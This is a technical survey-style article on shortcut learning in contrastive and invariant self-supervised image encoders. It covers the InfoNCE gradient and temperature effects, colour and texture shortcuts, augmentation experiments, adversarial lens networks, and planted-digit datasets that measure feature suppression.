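# Shortcut learning in invariant self-supervised learning, and the part played by the contrastive loss

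## Learning from augmented views, and what counts as a shortcut

Invariant self-supervised learning is a family of methods for training a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled data. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers known as an embedding. Training pushes the encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same input, for example two crops of one photograph with their colours shifted. An encoder that can match such copies must have learned something about each photograph, and engineers then reuse its embeddings for other tasks, such as naming the objects in new photographs.

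The encoder often learns less than those tasks need. Overall colour or fine texture can be enough to tell one photograph from thousands of others, and an encoder that relies on them may fail to represent shape. Many of these methods use a contrastive loss, which compares each input with others and pushes their embeddings apart. Some researchers attribute the failure to that loss, but the alterations, the optimiser and the data are also possible causes.

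### Views, negatives, head and probe

A program makes two altered copies of a photograph of a dog. For each copy, it cuts out a random patch, scales it back to full size and randomly distorts its colours. These alterations are called augmentations, and the two copies, called views, form a positive pair. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and gradient descent changes the encoder's weights to move the two embeddings closer together.

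If the loss only rewards matching positive pairs, an encoder can minimize it by giving every image the same embedding, which is useless. Contrastive methods prevent this by adding negatives, which are views of other images. The encoder must make each view, called the anchor, more similar to the other view of the same image than to the negatives. This task is called instance discrimination because each image is treated as its own class. A feature helps with the task only if it survives the augmentations, so that both views of the dog show it, and varies between images, so that it separates the dog from the negatives. The dog's shape meets both conditions, and the tint of the lawn behind it may too.

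Two methods made this recipe standard. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which uses all the other views in the current training batch as negatives, up to 16,382 per positive pair. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which instead draws its negatives from a queue of embeddings from recent batches. MoCo computes these embeddings with a slowly moving average of the encoder, so that older and newer entries stay comparable.

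In SimCLR, a small network called the projection head sits between the encoder and the loss. With the standard ResNet-50 encoder, the head reduces the encoder's output from 2,048 numbers to 128, and the loss operates on those. After training, engineers discard the head and keep the encoder, because the loss makes the head's output insensitive to the augmentations and so removes information that a later task may need. Chen and colleagues checked this by training further networks to predict how an image had been altered. These networks could tell which of four angles an image had been rotated by 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output, but only 25.6% of the time, about chance, from the head's output. On object classification, the layer before the head beat the layer after it by more than ten percentage points. A feature can therefore be missing from the vectors that the loss compares but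 present one layer earlier, so whether an experimenter finds it can depend on which layer they examine.

Researchers usually test whether an embedding contains a feature with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its embeddings with labels for the feature, and measure accuracy on held-out images. A high score means that the feature can be read from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. A low score is weaker evidence that the feature is missing, because the embedding may hold it in a form that no weighted sum recovers. A score above chance doesn't prove that the encoder learned anything in training, because a network with random weights reaches 1.4% on the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, where guessing gives 0.1%.

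### InfoNCE and its gradient

SimCLR and MoCo both use a loss called InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced as the cross-entropy for picking the positive out of a set that otherwise holds negatives. Let $v$ be the anchor's embedding, $v^+$ that of its partner and $v_1^-,\dots,v_m^-$ those of the negatives, all scaled to length one. The similarity of two embeddings is their dot product, which then lies between $-1$ and $1$. Write $s^+ = v^\top v^+$ and $s_i = v^\top v_i^-$. With a temperature $\tau > 0$, the probability that the model assigns to the positive, and the loss, are

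$$p^+ = \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^m e^{s_i/\tau}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p^+ .$$

Scaling to length one prevents a network from making the probabilities arbitrarily sharp just by lengthening all its vectors, as Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*.

To get the gradient, write the loss as $\ell = -s^+/\tau + \log\big(e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}\big)$. Differentiating the first term by $s^+$ gives $-1/\tau$, and the second gives $p^+/\tau$. For a negative only the second term counts. With $p_i$ for the probability that falls on negative $i$,

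$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^+} = -\frac{1 - p^+}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \frac{p_i}{\tau}.$$

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, derive the matching result for the embeddings. A descent step moves $v^+$ towards the anchor with strength $(1-p^+)/\tau$ and each negative away from it with strength $p_i/\tau$. Because the probabilities sum to one, the strengths for the negatives add up to the strength for the positive, as Wang and Liu (2020) observe in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. The factor $1-p^+$ also scales the whole update to the anchor, as *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) makes explicit.

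So the pull is proportional to one minus the probability of the positive, whatever feature produced that probability. If colour alone brings $p^+$ close to one, the gradient nearly vanishes, which is called saturation, and little pressure remains to learn anything about shape.

Numbers make the effect of temperature plain. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and each of three negatives has 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the positive contributes $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$ and the negatives together $3e^{0.4} \approx 4.48$, so $p^+ \approx 0.525$ and the loss is about 0.64. At temperature 0.1 the contributions are $e^{8} \approx 2981$ and $3e^{2} \approx 22$, so $p^+ \approx 0.993$ and the loss is about 0.007. The embeddings are the same in both cases, yet the pull on the positive is some thirteen times weaker at the lower temperature. Now move one negative up to similarity 0.7, which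 makes it a hard negative, one that the current encoder finds similar to the anchor:

| Similarities of the negatives | Temperature | $p^+$ | Loss | Pull on the positive | Share of the push on the nearest negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 58% |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.728 | 0.32 | 2.72 | 99% |

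When an anchor has a hard negative, a lower temperature gives a stronger gradient, and nearly all of the repulsion acts on that negative. A small temperature therefore reduces the influence of anchors that the encoder already separates well and concentrates training on those with hard negatives. If the encoder relies on colour, the hard negatives are images of similar colour, and it needs some other feature to tell them apart.

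A photograph's nearest negatives often show the same kind of thing, such as another dog, and pushing them away breaks up groupings that a later classifier would use. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. As the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero, only the single nearest negative counts, and their model learned nothing useful. As $\tau$ goes to infinity, every negative is pushed away equally, and results fell well below those of the ordinary loss, though they recovered once Wang and Liu manually restricted the loss to pushing away hard negatives. In SimCLR, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was highest at an intermediate temperature, with 59.7% at 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1.

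The same experiment shows that success at instance discrimination is only loosely related to representation quality. At temperature 0.05 the model picked the right partner 90.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% at 0.1, but did worse under the probe. When Chen and colleagues removed the scaling to length one, the model picked the right partner 92.1% of the time, but its accuracy under the probe fell to 57.0%.

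### Alignment and uniformity

The two terms of the loss in the derivation above have separate jobs. The first, $-s^+/\tau$, falls as positive pairs agree more closely, a property that Wang and Isola call alignment. The second falls as embeddings spread out over the sphere of unit vectors, which they call uniformity. They proved that the split becomes exact as the number of negatives $M$ grows without bound. The sum over negatives grows with $M$, so one first subtracts $\log M$; then, for an encoder $f$,

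$$\lim_{M\to\infty} \big(\mathcal{L} - \log M\big) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the data, $x$ and $x^+$ are the two views of a positive pair, and $x^-$ is a random negative. The first term is smallest exactly when both views of every image get the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if some encoder can achieve that. The distance from the limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. On a finite set of images, no encoder can do both, since perfect alignment sends all views of an image to one point and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

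Neither term depends on what the features represent. Wang and Liu illustrate this by swapping the embeddings of two images, along with those of all their views, which leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore be the same whether a dog's embedding lies among those of other dogs or those of lorries. Since the loss as a function of embeddings does not draw similar objects together, something else must do so in a real encoder, and Wang and Liu credit heavy augmentation and the abstraction that convolutional networks perform. The loss does not favour colour over shape, but it does not prevent an encoder from settling on colour either.

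The form of the spreading term seems to matter little for overall quality. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) replaced the even spread over a sphere with other target distributions, such as a normal distribution or an even spread over a cube. The differences in linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet disappeared when they used a three-layer projection head. However, this accuracy is an average over object classes, which may not reveal that the encoder has dropped a feature.

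In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) attribute the benefit of contrastive learning to learning density ratios, which measure how much likelier a view is given its partner than it is in general. An older account explains contrastive learning by mutual information, a measure of how much one view reveals about the other. Minimising InfoNCE raises a lower bound on mutual information, but Ryu and colleagues show that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of it. Their corrected version estimates mutual information accurately but brought no gain on later tasks.

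### Training without negatives, and the encoders now in use

Some methods avoid the constant solution without using negatives. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL), train a network to predict what a slowly moving average of itself outputs for the other view. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, pull the embeddings of the two views together while keeping the variance of each dimension above a threshold and the correlations between dimensions near zero. In the comparison that Bardes and colleagues compiled for ResNet-50 encoders, linear probes on ImageNet reached 69.3% accuracy for SimCLR, 74.3% for BYOL and 73.2% for VICReg, against 76.5% for a network trained with labels. Good object classification therefore does not require a contrastive loss. These accuracies don't show whether removing that loss also keeps the encoder from neglecting features,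 because BYOL and VICReg still train the encoder to match views, and it can do so using an easy feature.

The leading image encoders of 2025 and 2026 have moved away from plain InfoNCE between two views. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on images without captions. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026) writes out the DINOv3 loss as a weighted sum of four terms. The first is self-distillation, which trains a student network to match the output of a slowly updated teacher on a different view, much as in BYOL. The second trains the model to predict masked patches, and the third spreads embeddings out. The fourth, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the model.

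The main rivals learn from captions. *SigLIP 2* (2025) combines caption writing with a sigmoid loss, which judges each image and caption as a match or a mismatch. It adds self-distillation and masked prediction in the last fifth of training. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that contrastive training on images and text alone was enough for strong general embeddings, though the best ones were in the network's middle layers. Other current encoders predict visual features in video, as V-JEPA 2.1 does, or learn from several trained models at once. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) describes C-RADIOv4 as a distillation of DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and the segmentation model SAM 3.

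*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared four pretraining objectives inside multimodal models and found that none was best in every category. According to *RADIO1D* (2026), developers of vision-language models widely choose SigLIP 2, while DINOv3 leads on tasks that need a prediction for every pixel. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains part of this pattern by noting that captions rarely mention exact pose or contact, so nothing in image-text training pushes the encoder to represent geometry. The same explanation applies directly to shortcuts.

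### Shortcut, suppression and their neighbours

The term "shortcut" comes from supervised learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training set, every star lies at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new images with the same layout but does no better than chance when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned their positions. People would have sorted by shape, but nothing in the training images marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

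In self-supervised learning the training task is to match views, so a shortcut is a feature that solves this task but does not help when the embeddings are used later. It need not be a property of the image. Kaiming He and colleagues found that MoCo reached a low loss without learning good representations when the encoder used batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using statistics from the whole batch. Those statistics probably revealed which views belonged together. They fixed the problem by shuffling the images between processors so that a view and its partner no longer shared a batch.

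Feature suppression is a model's failure to learn some features when it learns a shortcut. Robinson and colleagues use the term for a model that relies on some of the available predictive features and ignores the rest. Chen, Luo and Li speak of competing features. For example, both views of an image share its colour distribution and its object class, and the colour distribution can keep the encoder from learning the class.

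Dimensional collapse, in which embeddings vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions, is a different failure from feature suppression, though the two can coincide. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that its 128-dimensional embeddings collapsed in this way despite the negatives. An encoder could use only two directions, one for colour and one for shape, and suppress neither feature, or it could fill all 128 with fine gradations of colour and hold no trace of shape. Collapse also causes suppression when a collapsed direction was the only one carrying some feature. Jing and colleagues show that, in a linear model, this happens along directions where the augmentations vary the input more than the data do.

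Suppression also differs from a spurious correlation with a label. A classifier that has seen cows only on pasture may use grass to recognise them and miss a cow on a beach. This fault depends on grass and the label "cow" occurring together in the training set, so adding photographs of cows on beaches would weaken it. Instance discrimination has no such label, and suppression can occur even when colour and shape are statistically independent, because each separately helps to tell images apart. Balancing the dataset removes the correlation but leaves colour as useful for matching views as before.

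Without labels, whether a feature is a shortcut depends only on the task the embeddings are later used for. Colour is a shortcut if that task is to tell cups from bowls, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones. Designers guess at the later task when they choose augmentations. Strong colour distortion makes colour less useful for matching views and favours features that survive it, which helps separate cups from bowls but makes sorting tomatoes harder. A claim that an encoder has taken a shortcut therefore has to name the task that suffers, and a linear probe for that task is the usual way to test it.

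## Colour statistics in image crops

The best-known shortcut in contrastive learning is a photograph's mix of colours. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, almost any crop is mostly green and brown, even if it shows a different part of the dog from another crop. Two crops of the photograph therefore have similar colour histograms, which count the pixels in each range of intensity, while most other photographs have different ones. A network can often use this similarity alone to find the matching crop in a large batch.

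### Cropping with and without colour distortion

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested which augmentations SimCLR needs. They cropped each ImageNet photograph at random and scaled the crop to a fixed size. Then they applied one augmentation, or two in a row, to one copy of the crop and left the other copy unchanged. This design lowers accuracy, but it let them study colour distortion without a difference in cropping between the two views.

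Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet was 33.1% with a further random crop alone and 18.8% with colour distortion alone. It rose to 56.3% with cropping followed by colour distortion, and to 55.8% with the order reversed. No single augmentation produced a good representation, even though the encoder could match the views almost perfectly during training.

Cropping and colour distortion work well together because each removes an easy solution that the other leaves open. If only the colours change, both views show the same patch with every edge in the same place, so the encoder can match them by fine layout. Cropping alone moves the edges but leaves the colour histogram much the same. Other results from the experiment fit this account. The next-best augmentation to combine with cropping was Sobel filtering, which reduces an image to its edges and so also discards most of its colour; that pair reached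 about 46%. Cropping followed by rotation, which doesn't alter the histogram, reached only 30.2%. However, Chen and colleagues offered the histogram explanation as a conjecture. They plotted histograms to show that crops of one image resemble each other and differ from crops of another image. This shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the encoder uses it.

When the encoder can't match crops by colour, it learns more from matching them. Chen and Hinton (2020), in *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, point out that one crop sometimes lies inside the other and sometimes beside it. The encoder then has to relate a part to the whole or to a neighbouring part. In a photo of a dog, features that capture what dogs look like help with both.

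In the ordinary set-up, with both views augmented, SimCLR's accuracy kept rising as colour distortion got stronger, from 59.6% at one eighth of the default strength to 63.2% at full strength. The accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. This difference would be expected if the distortion mainly blocks a shortcut in the matching task. Colour alone doesn't predict ImageNet's labels well, so a network trained with labels has less need of the distortion.

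Grill and colleagues repeated the test on SimCLR and on their own method, BYOL, which has no negatives. Colour distortion has two parts, a random shift of the colours (jitter) and an occasional conversion to greyscale, and they removed these separately and together:

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Without colour jitter | 63.7% | 71.8% |
| Without greyscale | 61.9% | 70.3% |
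| Without either | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Crops only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

Either part of the colour augmentation provides most of the benefit when the other is missing. Without both, SimCLR loses 22 points and BYOL loses nine. This is some evidence that the contrastive loss encourages the colour shortcut. Once colour separates a view from its negatives, InfoNCE gives little further gradient, whereas BYOL's loss stays high until the network predicts everything in its teacher's output, including any features besides colour. But the two methods also differ in their architecture and in the use of a slowly averaged teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. BYOL's drop is also large for a method that has no negatives, which suggests that the contrastive loss is not the only cause.

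A second training task can also reduce the dependence on colour distortion. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) reports that removing colour jitter lowered BYOL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points. When the encoder also had to predict how far an image had been rotated, accuracy fell by 0.61 points. Rotating an image doesn't change its colour histogram, so the histogram doesn't help the encoder predict the rotation.

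### Colour fringes and the position of a patch

Colour had already provided a shortcut in an earlier self-supervised task. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring patches out of a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. A network that recognises a cat's ear and a cat's mouth can tell that the mouth belongs below. The researchers took both patches from the same photograph partly because colour and lighting would have been enough to spot a patch from a different one.

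To keep the network from relying on lines and textures that run from one patch into the next, they also left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each at random by up to seven pixels. The network still learned a shortcut. Some of the patches it treated as similar came from the same place in different photographs, whatever they showed.

The cause was chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens bends different wavelengths of light by different amounts. In some cameras this shrinks the green channel slightly towards the centre of the image, leaving faint green and magenta fringes along edges. The direction and width of the fringes depend on where the edge lies relative to the centre. A network that detects them can locate each patch in the photograph and subtract one position from the other to get the relative position.

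To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the component of each pixel's colour along the green–magenta axis, a change that people can hardly see, the error rose to 0.321. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from legitimate cues such as sky at the top. As an alternative remedy, they replaced two of the three colour channels with noise, which worked about as well. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposed a gentler fix, which blurs the colour channels but leaves brightness sharp. This removes the fringes and keeps broad patterns of colour.

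### Training a network to remove shortcuts

In both cases, someone had to notice the shortcut before designing an augmentation against it. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) tried to automate the search in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They reasoned that the features an encoder learns first are also the easiest for an adversary to learn to destroy.

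Their adversary is a small image-to-image network, which they call a lens, placed in front of the encoder. It takes a photograph $x$ and outputs an altered photograph $g(x)$ of the same size. The encoder $f$ trains on the altered photograph to reduce the usual loss $\ell$, while the lens trains to reduce

$$-\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert x - g(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the training target, for example the angle by which a program rotated the photograph. The first term rewards the lens for raising the encoder's loss. The second charges it for every pixel it changes, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Without that charge the lens could simply blank out the image. The lens has 3.87 million parameters, less than a sixth of the encoder's number, and its architecture makes it easy to pass an image through unchanged.

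The lens can't distinguish a watermark from a dog's eyes if both make the training task easy. Minderer and colleagues accept this because a later task might need either one. In most of their experiments, they therefore train the encoder on original and altered images together, then join the embeddings of the two versions for the probe.

They first added shortcuts to CIFAR-10 images deliberately, using rotation prediction as the training task. When they drew a small arrow in each image that showed which way was up, linear-probe accuracy on object classification fell from 81.8% on clean images to 17.8%. With the lens, it recovered to 76.8%. Adding a colour fringe instead gave similar results, with 19.3% accuracy without the lens and 73.5% with it.

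On ImageNet, with no deliberately added shortcuts, the gains were much smaller, between 1.8 and 3.7 percentage points across four training tasks. In Exemplar, the task closest to instance discrimination, the encoder matches eight altered copies of each photograph. Accuracy on this task rose from 43.7% to 46.1%, and the lens mostly shifted the colour of the entire image, which suggests that average colour was the shortcut. On Doersch's patch task, the lens altered the colour fringes at sharp edges.

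The training data also affected what the lens changed. Dogs are over-represented in ImageNet, and all the images that a lens trained on ImageNet altered far more than a lens trained on frames from YouTube videos did contained dogs. The video-trained lens mainly altered overlaid text and straight horizontal and vertical edges, probably because many videos have black bars around the picture. A feature common in the training data becomes easier to learn, and so more likely to serve as a shortcut, even when the loss function stays the same.

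SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 68.9% without the lens and lower with it at every setting of $\lambda$. The lens had learned to reduce colour saturation and blur fine detail, which is roughly what SimCLR's augmentations already do. When Minderer and colleagues removed those augmentations, the lens helped, but not enough to make up for their removal.

On other tests the lens did improve SimCLR. One test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and records which one the network names. SimCLR based 28.9% of its decisions on shape without the lens and over 40% with it. Its average score on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5. Nearly all of the gain came from specialised images and from tasks about the structure of a scene, while scores on ordinary photographs fell by about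 a point. Judging by ImageNet accuracy alone, one would have concluded that there was no shortcut left to remove.

The penalty on changed pixels limits how well the lens can remove colour shortcuts. Shifting the colour of a whole image incurs a much larger penalty than painting over a small logo, and *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes the lens mainly as a tool for removing local shortcuts like the logo. On the patch task, the lens could replace random colour dropping but not the standardisation of each patch's colours.

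### Texture and random cropping

Colour distortion leaves texture largely intact, so a dog's fur looks like fur in both views, whatever its tint. Researchers usually measure how much a network relies on texture with the images that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, in which shape and texture conflict. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either shape or texture.

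In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) gave these images to eight contrastive encoders and 24 networks trained with labels. Most of the contrastive encoders relied on texture as strongly as the labelled networks did and tended to make mistakes on the same images. The three SimCLR models relied on texture less, for 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions, but so did one of the labelled networks, at 60.7%. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether SimCLR's advantage came from its loss or its augmentations.

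A control experiment by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, points to the augmentations. They trained ResNet-50 encoders on several objectives, froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top with ImageNet labels:

| Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Exemplar | 14.4% |
| Labels, standard augmentations | 21.9% |
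| Rotation prediction | 32.3% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% |
| Labels, SimCLR's augmentations | 40.4% |

With the same augmentations, the labelled network relied on shape slightly more than SimCLR did. Exemplar and SimCLR both match views of the same photograph against views of others, yet they fall on opposite sides of the ordinary labelled network. Exemplar's augmentations were weaker, just crops and greyscale, though its loss differed too. (Minderer and colleagues' figure for SimCLR without the lens was some eight points lower than the one here, so shape biases are only safe to compare within one study.)

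Random cropping reduces shape bias, the opposite effect of colour distortion. The standard recipe takes crops covering 8% to 100% of the image. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this makes shape unreliable, because a small crop can keep a patch of a dog's fur but lose its outline. When they replaced random crops with centre crops, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in three other architectures. In another series of experiments, adding colour distortion, blur and noise to random cropping raised shape bias to 36.1%, and then requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%. Over this series, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 73.5%.

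All of these cropping experiments used networks trained with labels. The effect may well be stronger in contrastive training, where a feature is useful only if both views show it. Two small crops of a dog may share no part of its outline, but they will probably both show its fur. Random cropping therefore probably favours texture, but designers can't simply drop it, because instance discrimination needs it to learn useful features. SimCLR did poorly when it used colour distortion alone.

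Shape bias measures which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture conflict, so an encoder with a low shape bias may still hold shape information that the classifier ignores. Hermann and colleagues found this in a ResNet-50 that was trained with labels and decided mostly by texture. A linear classifier applied to its last convolutional layer identified the shape category of images with conflicting cues 66.2% of the time and the texture category 80.9% of the time. Guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time.

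### What an encoder loses with colour

Colour distortion has a cost for tasks that need colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, mention telling red cars from yellow ones and identifying species of birds. The cost shows up in practice too. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to pictures of the northern lights and found that colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the embeddings worse for clustering and other uses. Its authors left it out. (Augmentations can do a different kind of harm when attributes are correlated in the data, which a later section covers.)

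The clearest measurement of the information lost through invariance concerns rotation. Xiao and colleagues trained MoCo on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and probed its embeddings for which of four angles an image had been rotated by. Accuracy was 61.1%. Adding random rotation to the augmentations reduced this to 43.3% and lowered object classification accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%. Rotating both views by the same angle, so that the encoder no longer had to ignore rotation, raised rotation accuracy only to 45.5% and lowered object classification accuracy further, to 78.1%.

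Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC) gives one encoder several projection heads, each with its own embedding space. Suppose the augmentations are rotation and colour distortion. LooC makes an anchor view of each photograph and three other views. One has a new angle and new colours, one has the anchor's angle but new colours, and one has the anchor's colours but a new angle. The first head is trained to match the anchor to the view in which both differ, as in ordinary contrastive learning. The colour head is trained to match the anchor to the view with the same colours and to treat the other two as negatives, although they come from the same photograph.

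These extra negatives show the same dog on the same lawn, so the colour head can only reject them by representing colour. The rotation head has to represent the angle for the same reason. The heads share one encoder, which must therefore keep both kinds of information, although the first head can still learn to discard them. In the rotation test, LooC reached 65.2% on the angle and 80.2% on objects, beating MoCo with rotation added on both.

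For later tasks, engineers can use the encoder's output or, in a version called LooC++, the joined outputs of all the heads. Xiao and colleagues trained LooC++ with colour, rotation and texture augmentations and probed it on photographs of 1,010 species of plants and animals. The head invariant to all three augmentations gave 38.5% accuracy. Adding the colour head raised this to 42.9%, and using every head gave 45.9%.

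Some of that gain comes from the extra heads giving the probe more features, rather than from recovered information. A version of MoCo with several ordinary heads and the same augmentations reached 43.4%, so the LooC design accounts for the remaining 2.5 points. The benefit was also not specific to colour. The texture head alone added as much as the colour head on the species task, and the colour head added less than either of the others on flowers, where colour might be expected to matter most.

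LooC can only preserve what its designer has listed as an augmentation. Colour distortion cannot block shortcuts it leaves unchanged, such as the digits that other researchers have planted in images. Restoring information can also restore the shortcut. When Xiao and colleagues tested their classifiers on images corrupted by noise, blur and bad weather, adding the texture head lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 44.1%. The classifier, trained on clean images, had relied on texture again, which the corruptions damage.

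## Digits and random bits planted in images

Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets in which they controlled the competing feature, to measure how strong a shortcut has to be before it displaces other features. Experiments on colour can't show this, because nobody knows exactly how much the colour histogram of an ordinary photograph reveals about which image a crop came from. The first dataset adds handwritten digits to photographs, the second puts a large and a small digit on the same canvas, and the third adds channels of random bits. The two views of an image share the planted feature as well as the original content, so an ideal encoder would represent both.

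### Handwritten digits on photographs

The first dataset, DigitOnImageNet, combines ImageNet photographs with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Chen, Luo and Li chose one digit image for each photograph and added its pixel values in nine fixed places before applying SimCLR's usual crops and colour distortion. With nine copies, most crops should contain at least part of a digit, and colour distortion doesn't hide its shape.

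The number of distinct digit images overlaid on ImageNet photographs ranged from zero to all 60,000 in MNIST's training set, with two differently written sevens counted as two images. With only one digit image, every photograph has the same overlay, which doesn't help to tell photographs apart. With 60,000, only about 21 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs share any given digit image, so an encoder that recognises individual digit images can rule out nearly all negatives without representing anything in the photograph.

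Chen, Luo and Li trained SimCLR at temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and probed the encoder for both digits and objects. As the number of digit images rose, accuracy on digits rose and accuracy on ImageNet's object classes fell sharply. The training loss also tended to fall as they added digit images, which fits the idea that the digits made matching easier. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. Some of the rise in digit accuracy may come from variety alone, since an encoder trained on 60,000 written digits is better prepared for new ones than an encoder trained on four. Variety cannot explain the fall in object accuracy, because the photographs stayed the same.

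A ResNet-50 trained on the same images with ImageNet labels kept almost the same accuracy however many digit images there were, so the digits don't cover up the objects. But this comparison is limited evidence about the loss, because the digits are very useful for matching views and unrelated to the object classes, so a network trained with labels gains nothing by using them. Such a network might well neglect the objects if the digits predicted its labels. Chen, Luo and Li mention that supervised networks may also suppress features, in a different form.

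Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With SimCLR's standard augmentations, a linear probe identified the object in 86.2% of plain images. Accuracy fell to 58.8% when they overlaid each image with four copies of a random MNIST digit, but only to 74.8% with randomly coloured letters and 76.0% with coloured squares, triangles and circles. Handwriting is a likelier explanation for this order than the number of classes, as there are 26 letters and only ten digits. Because handwriting varies, an MNIST digit identifies an image much more precisely than the digit's class alone would. The letters and shapes vary in colour, but SimCLR's colour distortion makes that variation less useful.

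### A large digit beside a small one

The second dataset, MultiDigits, varies how prominent the competing feature is. Each image is a 112 by 112 pixel canvas with MNIST digits on it.

Chen, Luo and Li first tested whether having several objects in an image is enough to hurt learning. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on canvases with up to 16 digits, each 28 pixels across and placed at random, and then probed it with one digit at a time. Accuracy was 98.9% after training with either one or eight digits per canvas, and 96.4% with 16, when many of the digits overlapped. A network with random weights reached 18%. SimCLR can therefore learn from crowded images if the objects are the same size.

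They then put two digits on each canvas. One was always 20 pixels across, and the other grew from 20 to 80 pixels. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the 20-pixel digit:

| Size of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
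| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 70 pixels | 19.8% | 74.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

An untrained network gets about 16.5% on the small digit, so a linear probe could recover almost nothing about that digit from SimCLR trained at temperature 0.2 once the other digit reached 70 pixels. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout.

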